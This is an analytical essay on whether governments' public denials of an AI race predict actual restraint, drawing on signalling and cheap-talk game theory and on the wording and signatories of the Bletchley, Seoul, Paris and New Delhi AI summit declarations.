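# Do government denials of an AI race predict restraint?

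## What a race, a disavowal and restraint mean here

Governments began publishing national strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017, first Canada and then China and Finland. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), a comparison of these documents, counts 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Since November 2023, governments have also signed joint declarations at a series of AI summits. The strategies and the declarations often conflict. A government that describes AI at home as a contest for wealth and power may tell a summit that AI is a shared task, or tell journalists that nobody should treat it as a race. Whether such denials predict what the government does next depends on what counts as a race, a denial and restraint.

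### Racing

An AI race is a competition in which each side speeds up its own AI development, or slows a rival's, for fear of falling behind. The definition includes fear because a government can speed up the use of AI without racing anyone, as when a health ministry buys software to read X-rays.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a narrower definition. It covers only artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. An actor races if the wish to get there before others is the main thing driving its policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They also say a race needs a finishing line, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. Government quarrels over chips, data centres and commercial models mostly have no finishing line, so the broader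 definition fits them better. But the paper usefully spells out what a decision to race commits a government to. The government should avoid rules and voluntary constraints that slow its own frontier work, and it should try to slow its competitors. Restraint means accepting such rules and constraints, and not trying to slow competitors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe, and reject, the reasoning that makes racing look unavoidable. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then scores higher whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and get 2 each instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They reject it as a picture of AI because they think racing endangers the racer far more than these scores imply, and because a country can influence whether its rival races.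 But a government that believes it faces this dilemma can sincerely want there to be no race, say so in public, and still race, so sincerity would not by itself make its denial a good forecast.

"Arms race" is a narrower term still. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon, though they allow that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that talk of an arms race is usually a political tool for demanding more spending or attacking whoever is in office. A government can therefore truthfully deny an arms race and still compete as hard as it can over chips and models. The summit texts have little bearing on military AI. A note on the Paris statement,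 reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

### Three kinds of official statement

An explicit disavowal is a government statement that AI is not, or should not be, a race or a contest between powers. One example is in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026), a transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The state broadcaster CCTV asked about Western reports that the global AI race had become a contest between China and the United States. Mao answered that AI should not belong to the big powers, and that even less should it be "dominated by contest and rivalry". Both kinds of statement count as disavowals, but saying that AI should not be a race is safer for a government, because it doesn't claim that no race exists or say anything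 about the government's own plans.

Cooperative language calls for joint work on AI without mentioning a race. In the UK Government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "resolve to work together in an inclusive manner" on shared risks and mention neither races nor rivals. Such language is weaker evidence of intent than a disavowal, partly because it is so common. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found that 65% of the national strategies it examined list international collaboration as an objective and 45% list national security. Since these shares total 110%, at least a tenth of the strategies must list both.

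Some official statements openly endorse racing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, begins: "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission advises Congress, so its recommendation is not in itself the government's position.

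Endorsements of this sort affect domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms race narrative as a central argument in the United States for limiting regulation, on the grounds that the country should win first and fix any problems later. Open endorsement may well go with less restraint, then. But a disavowal doesn't necessarily go with more, because a government can stop talking about a race without changing its policy.

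The same country can also say different things to different audiences. The United States signed the Bletchley text under President Biden. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the Axios journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had been "unusually blunt in private" and had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. Under Trump, the country published its plan to win the race, then seven months later endorsed a summit declaration that calls for more international cooperation. Some statements are hard to classify. In November 2026, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported both presidents' positions. Xi's call is cooperative language, but Trump's refusal does not by itself endorse racing, since a government can oppose global rules for reasons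 unrelated to a rival.

The best-known cooperative texts come from four summits. The fourth, in New Delhi, was the first held in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

| Summit | Host | Document | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
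| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

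The endorsers changed from one meeting to the next. China is missing from both lists in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris statement, in the copy from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists China but not the United States or the United Kingdom. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists all three. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) later reported 91 endorsers for New Delhi, two more than the embassy's copy lists.

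### Where restraint would show

Restraint means a government forgoing, slowing or accepting limits on something it could otherwise do in AI. This is a demanding definition because it excludes cases where the government lacked the ability to act.

In public spending, it would count as restraint if a government had the money and the plans for a national computing centre to train frontier models, but shrank or dropped the project. Cancelling it in a general round of cuts would not count, nor would moving the same money to a state bank where it no longer appears under AI. Not all AI spending feeds a race, since some of it pays for safety research or hospital software. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, similarly objects that the public investment figures in indexes ranking countries on AI cannot capture how differently governments spend the money. That is a reason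 to trust a change in one country's budget more than a ranking of many countries.

Export controls are rules on what firms may sell abroad, and in AI they mostly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. They relate to the second half of the definition of a race, slowing a rival. Restraint here means withdrawing a control, or not imposing one when the government has the legal power and a product worth controlling. The White House plan instead promises stricter enforcement and fewer loopholes. This test hardly applies to most countries on the summit lists, because they make nothing in this field that a rival could not get elsewhere. Motive also matters, because a government that lets chips through because the manufacturer wants the revenue leaves its rival unhindered but gives little sign of wanting to avoid a race.

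A safety commitment counts as restraint when it involves accepting a limit, such as a test that can delay a model's release, a level of risk above which nobody may deploy it, or a right of outsiders to inspect. Many commitments set no such limit. In Seoul, ministers said they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier models would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. Planning to define a threshold does not yet limit anything. An AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, costs significant money, but unless it can hold up a release, it adds knowledge without restricting development or deployment.

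It can be hard to judge whether an agreement shows restraint. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is restraint if either army now gives up a system it meant to build, but the agreement changes nothing if neither army had planned a system that it rules out.

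Companies build most frontier AI, which complicates these definitions. Lewis contrasts the classic arms race, in which two states piled up weapons, with today's dozens of private actors driven by profit and market forces. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* likewise describes the race to AGI that exists in practice as one between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. A government can therefore stay still while its industry accelerates, and a flat federal budget would be almost no evidence of whether America was holding back. In a country with a large AI industry, restraint has to show mainly in what the government asks of its companies. Declining to regulate them does not count as restraint, even though the government is doing less. The White House plan has separate items on removing regulation and on faster permits for chip factories and energy infrastructure.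 Both would speed up development, and neither need appear in a budget line for AI. A company's voluntary delay of a model does not count either, because the government has forgone nothing.

### What prediction requires

A disavowal predicts restraint if restraint is more likely after a disavowal than without one, other things being equal. In symbols, with C for a country's circumstances (its wealth, its industry, its rivals):

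P(restraint | disavowal, C) > P(restraint | no disavowal, C)

Casual arguments leave out the C. Suppose an invented country, Morvania, has a state budget of $3 billion a year, and a programme able to build frontier models costs $10 billion a year. In 2024 Morvania's president tells a summit that AI must never become a race, and in 2025 the country spends $6 million on AI. The forecast "they disavowed racing, so they will spend little" has come true, but it would also have come true if the president had sworn to win, because Morvania could not afford a frontier programme. A neighbour of the same size whose president kept quiet also spent $6 million, so the disavowal is associated with no difference in spending.

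If a table listed twenty countries like Morvania and two rich countries that boast of racing, disavowals would appear to predict restraint very well. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the governments that make a promise would have done what they promised anyway.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, nobody can credit Mao's statement in June 2026 with the absence of a Chinese crash programme. Her statement might still have been informative. Foreign governments cannot see Chinese intentions directly, so a statement that truthfully revealed them would help a forecaster even if it changed nothing in Beijing. Showing that a statement caused restraint takes much stronger evidence than showing that it predicted restraint.

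If no comparable government exists, researchers can compare a country with its own past. Suppose its AI budget grew by 40% a year before the disavowal. If the budget keeps growing at that rate afterwards, the country has shown no restraint, however small the sum. If growth stops, the cause may be restraint, but it may also be an election or a recession. The most convincing evidence would be growth that stops in the country that disavowed a race but continues in similar countries that did not.

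Such patterns will be hard to find, because few governments are able to race at the frontier. Most of the ninety-five national strategies belong to countries nearer to Morvania than to the United States. The summit endorsements are also of limited help. The United States, China and the United Kingdom are all on the New Delhi list, so an endorsement there cannot distinguish between them. China endorsed the Paris text and the other two did not, but the three countries differ in many other ways, and the text is cooperative language rather than a disavowal of racing. Even a clear difference in their later conduct would therefore not show that disavowals predict anything.

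### Three readings of a disavowal

A disavowal may be cheap talk, meaning that a government loses nothing by making it or breaking it. Governments that disavow a race would then behave like comparable governments that did not. It may instead be a costly signal, meaning that the government loses something by making it or by backing out. Governments that mean to race should then be reluctant to make one, and formal models of signalling set out this logic in detail. Or it may be a commitment that binds later. It would have little force when made, but courts, legislatures, allies or critics could later use it to constrain the government, so any restraint would come late and perhaps under a different leader.

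## Theory: when a statement reveals or binds a government

A statement can help a forecaster by revealing what a government already intends to do. It can also change what the government does later, because the government would face consequences for breaking its word. Political scientists call the first "signalling" and the second "commitment", and Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that her field often confused the two before the late 1990s. The difference matters for denials of an AI race because a binding statement can restrain even a government that was insincere when it spoke.

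### When free words carry information

Cheap talk can be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her ability when the employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

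In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed the case between these extremes, in which the speaker wants to shade the truth, but only somewhat. An equilibrium is a pattern of speaking and listening that neither side gains by abandoning. In every equilibrium they found, the speaker divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

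An example shows why vagueness helps. Put a government's restraint on a scale from 0 (an all-out race) to 100 (no frontier work at all). A rival thinks every value equally likely and acts on its best guess, and the government wants that guess to be 10 points too high. Precise claims fail, because the rival would subtract 10 from whatever it heard and the government would then add another 10. But two vague messages, "below 30" and "above 30", can work. The rival would guess 15 after the first and 65 after the second. A government at 20 wants the rival to guess 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says it is below 30. Claiming to be above 30 would raise the guess too far. A government at 35 wants a guess of 45, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says it is above 30. The more a government wants to exaggerate, the smaller the lower range must be. If it wants the guess to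 be 25 points too high, the lower range disappears and its statements convey no information.

So vagueness alone is not a reason to dismiss summit language. But the model applies only if the government would dislike being thought far more restrained than it is. It might, for example, fear that rivals would take advantage or that investors would move elsewhere. If it simply wants rivals to think it as harmless as possible, its statements are uninformative, like those of the applicant who wants the better-paid job regardless.

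Farrell and Rabin add that ignoring cheap talk is also always an equilibrium. If listeners ignore whatever is said, the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful, which justifies ignoring it. They consider this an absurd description of people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

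### Promises in a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

A disavowal is usually also a claim about future conduct, and Farrell and Rabin use two tests for such claims. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to do what it said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

The prisoner's dilemma fails both. In the table below, which uses Farrell and Rabin's numbers with the moves renamed, government A's points come first.

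| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A races | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Suppose A promises to hold back and B believes it. A still gets more by racing (8 points against 7), so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because A wants B to hold back whatever A plans to do. Talk therefore cannot help here, at least if the players care only about these points.

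In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Now the promise is self-committing. If A expects B to hold back, A gets 9 from keeping its word and 8 from racing, so it keeps its word. Promises alone might therefore move both governments from racing to restraint, although racing by both is also stable.

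Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that even here B learns nothing from the promise. If A secretly plans to race, it gets 8 when B holds back and only 7 when B races, so it still wants B to believe the promise. A government would therefore make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. Charness (1998) tested the disagreement experimentally in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*.

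Aumann's objection seems hard to avoid in AI. It would fail if a racing government preferred its rival to race too, but it is difficult to think of a government that would. With these payoffs, B also needs to be at least 87.5% sure that A will hold back before doing so itself, because at that probability the chance of earning 9 points is worth the same as racing. A promise that raises B's confidence from 50% to 70% is informative, but B should still race.

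Governments also do not know which of the two games they are in. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that theorists usually model distrust between states as uncertainty about whether the other side has prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt preferences. A government that explicitly denies it is racing is in effect claiming to have stag hunt preferences, which governments of both kinds would like others to believe they have.

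### How far a statement should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a government is restrained and a 70% chance that it is racing. Suppose also that 90% of restrained governments would disavow a race and so would 80% of racing ones. After hearing a disavowal, the analyst should calculate:

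P(restrained | disavowal) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%

The statement has moved the forecast by about three percentage points. Now suppose the government does something that 60% of restrained governments would do but only 10% of racing ones:

P(restrained | signal) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

Restrained governments are 6 times as likely as other governments to send this signal, but only 1.125 times as likely to disavow a race. The signal is therefore far better evidence of restraint, even though restrained governments are less likely to send it than to disavow a race (60% against 90%).

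When nearly all governments disavow a race, a forecaster can learn more from a refusal to do so than from a disavowal. In this example, 10% of restrained governments and 20% of racing ones refuse, so a refusal lowers the probability of restraint from 30% to about 18%, a much larger change than a disavowal produces.

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But disavowals can predict restraint by revealing intentions only if governments that are racing make them noticeably less often than governments that are not. Racing governments would do that only if a disavowal had some downside for them.

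### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties that voters or other audiences impose if the leader fails to follow through. They can also sink costs by paying for something at the outset, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

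The reason not to bluff is clearest with tied hands. A leader who means to follow through will never face the penalty for backing down, and so can make it as large as possible. A promise with a smaller penalty therefore looks like weakness, and a bluffer has to risk the full penalty or give up the bluff. Fearon admitted that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case, and called that a puzzle. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found one possible answer. Mobilising troops costs money now and improves the chance of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

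In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These two properties give four combinations, so there should be two more mechanisms. With instalment costs, the sender bears the cost in the future, whatever it does. With reducible costs, the sender bears the cost now but can recover some of it by following through.

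Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example from diplomacy | Examples in AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a nuclear base to defend an ally | Licensing and registration of algorithms; large testing facilities |
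| Tying hands | Later | Yes; keeping the promise avoids it | A public threat or promise | Policy statements; votes in multilateral bodies; public commitments to test models |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Running the base year after year | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for chip use in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes; following through recovers part of it | Bomb shelters, which make a war less costly to fight | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

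CSET's list classifies policy statements as tying hands, which seems too generous as a general rule. A statement ties a government's hands only if somebody would punish the government for breaking it; otherwise it is cheap talk. A reader therefore cannot tell from the text of a disavowal which it is, and the same declaration may tie the hands of some signatories but not others.

The sunk-cost examples raise a similar problem. Rivals can learn about a government's intentions from a testing facility only if a racing government would have been less likely to build it. But a racing government also wants reliable models, and may want to know exactly how dangerous they are.

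Scholars also disagree about how large audience costs are. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen great-power crises and found it hard to identify any in which audience costs mattered much. In those crises leaders were threatening to fight, and there are reasons to think a promise to hold back is harder to make credible.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A state wants to look more willing to fight than it may be when it makes a threat, but more harmless when it offers reassurance. Yoder argues that this reversal creates three obstacles, and all of them apply to AI.

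Shifts in power can make a state's cooperation uninformative. A rising state with hostile aims has reason to behave well while it is weak, since early aggression would provoke others into stopping its rise. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. American observers could learn little from its cooperation with American-led institutions, because a hostile China would have cooperated too. A government that is behind in AI has the same motive to call for an end to racing, because it would like the leader to slow down whether it plans to stay behind or to overtake.

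Another obstacle is that honest governments may be unwilling to send a costly signal of restraint. A determined state that carries out a threat does only what it already meant to do. Reassurance, however, usually requires giving up arms or depending on others, which leaves even a peaceful state more exposed, including to third parties. Suppose, in the earlier example, that only 20% of restrained governments were willing to send the costly signal, not 60%, while 10% of racing governments still sent it. The signal would then raise the estimated chance of restraint from 30% to 46%, not to 72%, and its absence would lower the estimate only to about 28%.

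Finally, a rival may not know which issues a government's good behaviour applies to. A government could accept strict limits on AI in hospitals, where it has no military interest, and hope that others read this as caution about AI in general. States making threats have less reason to create this kind of ambiguity, because they want concessions on the issue they care about most.

Audience costs probably weaken as well. Voters who would punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not mind a broken promise of friendliness towards a rival, and Yoder notes that experiments have found weak or no audience costs for breaking assurances. Allies could punish the government instead, but only if they disapprove of the change and can manage without the alliance. An ally that relies on American protection and distrusts China is unlikely to penalise Washington for speeding up.

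### A promise not to use AI against a rival's survival

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply signalling theory to an extreme scenario in which the United States may be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against every other state. A rival that expected this might start a preventive war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its rivals by using such an advantage to threaten their survival.

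They use "restraint" to mean keeping that promise. This is much narrower than forgoing or slowing something in AI, since the United States could keep the promise while building the most powerful systems in the world as fast as possible.

In their model, the United States is either benign or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States obtains its advantage and decides whether to trample the rival. Suppose each side loses 10 points in a war, an aggressive government gains 50 from trampling the rival and a benign one gains nothing, and the rival loses 100 if it is trampled.

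Sunk costs can't distinguish a benign government from an aggressive one in this setting. A benign government would sacrifice up to 10 points to avoid the war. An aggressive government would sacrifice up to 60, because avoiding the war saves it 10 and also gives it the chance to take 50. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the benign one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. This reasoning applies beyond Patell and Guest's case. If a racing government gains more from being believed than a restrained one does, willingness to bear such costs can be a poor guide to whether a government is racing.

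Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 50 points. With a penalty of 5 points, the aggressive government would still gain 45 by breaking its word. When the penalty is large enough, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it. The promise binds both equally, so the rival can't tell from it which kind it is facing. Patell and Guest also describe a special case in which the promise reveals the government's kind. This requires an aggressive government that would rather fight a war now than leave its advantage unused.

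Patell and Guest doubt that real audience costs could be large enough to bind a government. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States benefits. Other states normally enforce promises by threatening to withhold cooperation later, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. It might still keep its promise because it would rather be admired than rule as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest think this motive is probably not enough by itself.

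These doubts are part of what they call the power shift problem. The signal has to constrain a future government that is far stronger than the present one, and a penalty that looks huge today may look trivial to that government. The type shift problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office or because power alters the existing ones. Using the same numbers, the rival would lose 10 by going to war now and 100 if a benign government later turned aggressive. If it sees more than a 10% chance of that change, it should attack even after a perfectly convincing signal. The shift in American AI policy from President Biden to President Trump is a milder example.

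Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising because these don't depend on angry voters or on other states keeping their leverage. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips abroad, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. They concede that such schemes are far outside normal policy and that the sum at stake might still be too small. They class ordinary diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but think steady repetition carries some information, partly because each new assurance is fresh evidence that intentions have not changed.

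Their conclusion is more hopeful than the model suggests, because real rivals are uncertain, and weak signals can be enough when a rival's fear is already moderate. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against other countries. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the one before, it sees a 12.5% chance of all three, only a little above the 10% at which war becomes worthwhile. Lowering the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way from 50% to 35% brings the total below 9%, and the rival does not go to war. If the rival had been certain on all three points, the United States would have had to bring the total down from 100%.

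How moderate it is depends on whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could test such an attack beforehand. In the same collection, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if the strike is impossible. Patell and Guest's case requires only that leaders believe such a strike is possible.

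The power shift problem is less severe for a promise to slow down than for a promise not to trample, because other states can see within months whether a government has cut a budget or lifted an export control, and they still have the means to respond. But slowing down gives up capability now, while promising not to trample gives up only one use of that capability later. A government might sincerely promise not to trample and never consider slowing down. The type shift problem applies to both promises.

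### How weak words can bind later

In *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of the European Union's eastward enlargement, the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described one way a government's past statements can constrain it, which he called rhetorical entrapment. A government first endorses a principle in public, perhaps only for convenience. Later it wants to make a decision that conflicts with the principle. Someone who wants the opposite decision, often for selfish reasons, quotes the government's own words and accuses it of inconsistency. The government can repudiate the principle, but then its future appeals to principle will persuade nobody. If it has no good argument that the principle doesn't apply, it may give way to protect its standing, even though nobody has changed their mind.

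A minister might tell an AI summit that safety must come before competition, then propose two years later to exempt frontier developers from testing so that they can catch up with a foreign rival. If an opposition member then reads the summit speech aloud in parliament and an allied government asks whether it still stands, the minister might keep the tests.

A government can also escape a charge of inconsistency by reinterpreting its earlier words, denying that they cover the case, or appealing to a competing value such as national security. Entrapment therefore works best when the words are clear and the government cares what its accusers think. The United States and China share little of the sense of community that would make each care about the other's criticism, so pressure on either is more likely to come from its own institutions or its allies.

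Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described a more institutional way to bind governments in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). Hard law is legally binding, precise, and interpreted or enforced by a body to which governments have delegated that job. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these three respects. Governments often choose soft law because it is quicker to negotiate, requires them to give up less sovereignty, and lets them learn over time when they are unsure what they will need.

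Soft law can harden one dimension at a time:

1. Governments issue a declaration that names a problem but obliges nobody to do anything.
2. A later meeting makes it more precise, for instance by defining a level of risk that developers must not exceed.
3. Governments give a body the job of testing models against that level and reporting the results.
4. A legislature or a treaty makes compliance compulsory, and courts can then enforce it.

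Ministers in Seoul planned to take the second step by identifying risk thresholds, but the later steps may not follow. Abbott and Snidal thought soft law was often useful in its own right and not merely a stage on the way to hard law, so a declaration may stay soft for decades because governments prefer it that way. Even if binding rules do follow, the declaration may not have caused them, since all the signatories may have wanted such rules from the start. Better evidence that a declaration binds governments would be a government that came to oppose the rule but accepted it because of what it or its predecessor had signed.

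Vague statements are harder to use to bind a government in this way. In Crawford and Sobel's model, vague words can be believable when precise ones are not, but critics need precise words to show that a government has contradicted itself. "AI should not be a race" is compatible with almost any budget, while a promise to test every frontier model before release is easy to check. Governments that foresee entrapment will presumably keep their wording loose. If they do, willingness to sign precise text is a costly signal, because critics could later use that text against the signatory.

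### What each reading predicts

Cheap talk and commitments that bind later look alike at first, because neither changes conduct immediately, and only three years have passed since Bletchley. A difference is more likely to appear later, especially when a government breaks its promise or a new leader inherits it. A costly signal should be detectable sooner, because only some governments would be willing to make the statement. The exception is a penalty so large that every government makes the promise and keeps it. There would then be no silent governments for comparison, so the effect could be detected only by comparing each country's conduct with its own past.

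| What to observe | Cheap talk | Costly signal | Commitment that binds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who disavows a race | Racing and restrained governments at similar rates | Mostly restrained governments; racing ones refuse or insist on exceptions | Governments of both kinds, because the words look harmless |
| Conduct in the first year or two | No different from similar governments that stayed silent | More restraint than similar governments that stayed silent | Little or no difference |
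| Conduct several years later | Still no difference | Restraint lasts while the cost does, and may end with a change of leader | Restraint grows, even under leaders who never made the promise |
| What follows a breach | Few people notice and nobody exacts a price | The government loses votes, allies, money or assets | Courts, legislators, allies or critics cite the old words, and the government retreats or has to defend itself |
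| What happens to the wording | It stays vague or changes with fashion | It names limits and penalties from the start | It becomes more precise and moves into laws or the mandates of official bodies |
| Strongest evidence against the reading | Racing governments avoid making the statement | Governments break the promise and pay nothing | Years pass and nobody uses the words against the government |

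## The wording of summit declarations and national strategies

The four AI summits produced five main texts, since leaders and ministers in Seoul issued one each. None of the five contains the word "race", mentions rivals or promises a slower pace. The Bletchley declaration comes closest to describing a race when it refers to "the acceleration of investment in technology", but the UK Government's text presents this as a reason to study risks urgently, not to invest less. Two later texts favour more speed. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers are "committed to supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies", and the New Delhi endorsers write of accelerating AI adoption in science.

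A government that had signed all five texts could therefore double its spending on frontier models the next day without breaking its word.

### How far the verbs bind

Treaties usually create obligations with the word "shall", which appears in none of the five documents. The verbs in these documents range from ones that require nothing of a signatory to ones with which it promises something.

| Verb | What the signatory undertakes | Example |
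|---|---|---|
| "note", "take note of" | Nothing | Governments in New Delhi take note of a charter on wider access to AI resources |
| "recognise", "acknowledge", "affirm" | To hold an opinion | Ministers in Seoul recognise their role in setting up frameworks for managing risks from frontier models |
| "encourage", "call for" | To ask others to act | Governments at Bletchley encourage developers to be open about how they plan to handle harmful capabilities |
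| "plan to", "aim to", "strive to" | To try | Ministers in Seoul plan to share data for testing models, "as appropriate" |
| "resolve to", "are committed to", "will" | To do something | Governments at Bletchley resolve to support an international network of safety research |

Summit declarations and national strategies rarely use their strongest verbs for limits on AI. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to work together through existing forums, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support the research network, and keep up a global dialogue while continuing research. Only the commitment on frontier risks includes any action against a risk, and it is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Because "as appropriate" qualifies only "act", a government that studies a danger and does nothing has kept this promise as long as it considers action inappropriate. The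 declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

The Seoul ministers used "committed" four times: for an environment that helps innovation, wider availability of AI resources, AI education, and advances in the technology. Under the heading of safety, they only recognised, acknowledged, encouraged and planned. Their pledge on risk thresholds is a plan "with the ambition of developing proposals". The leaders' text, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), is no stronger on safety. The leaders support efforts to create AI safety institutes, strive to promote cooperation between them, and only "note" the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit.

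In Paris, the participants said they would keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, neither of which would limit what anyone builds.

The New Delhi text is the weakest. In the copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the endorsers "take note of" six initiatives, a phrase that the UN General Assembly decided in 2001 expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The text uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. The declaration is itself non-binding, and it mostly notes frameworks that would not bind governments even if they approved them.

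The subject matter changed too. The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley text (counting "risk-based") and 22 times in the Seoul ministers' text, but once in the Paris text and never in the New Delhi text. "Frontier" also disappears after Seoul. The wording became more precise between 2023 and 2024 and then less so, which weakens the case for reading these declarations as commitments that bind later. Anyone who wants to quote a government's own words about frontier risk back to it has to use the older texts. They can still be quoted, because the Paris signatories commended both earlier summits and no later text withdraws anything from the earlier ones.

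### Who signed and who refused

Bletchley also produced a text on testing models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names only ten countries and the EU, alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul leaders' declaration six months later. China, which had signed the main Bletchley text, is missing from both. Governments may become choosier as a text gets closer to a concrete limit. But hosts decide whom to invite to a session, so these lists alone can't show that China refused anything.

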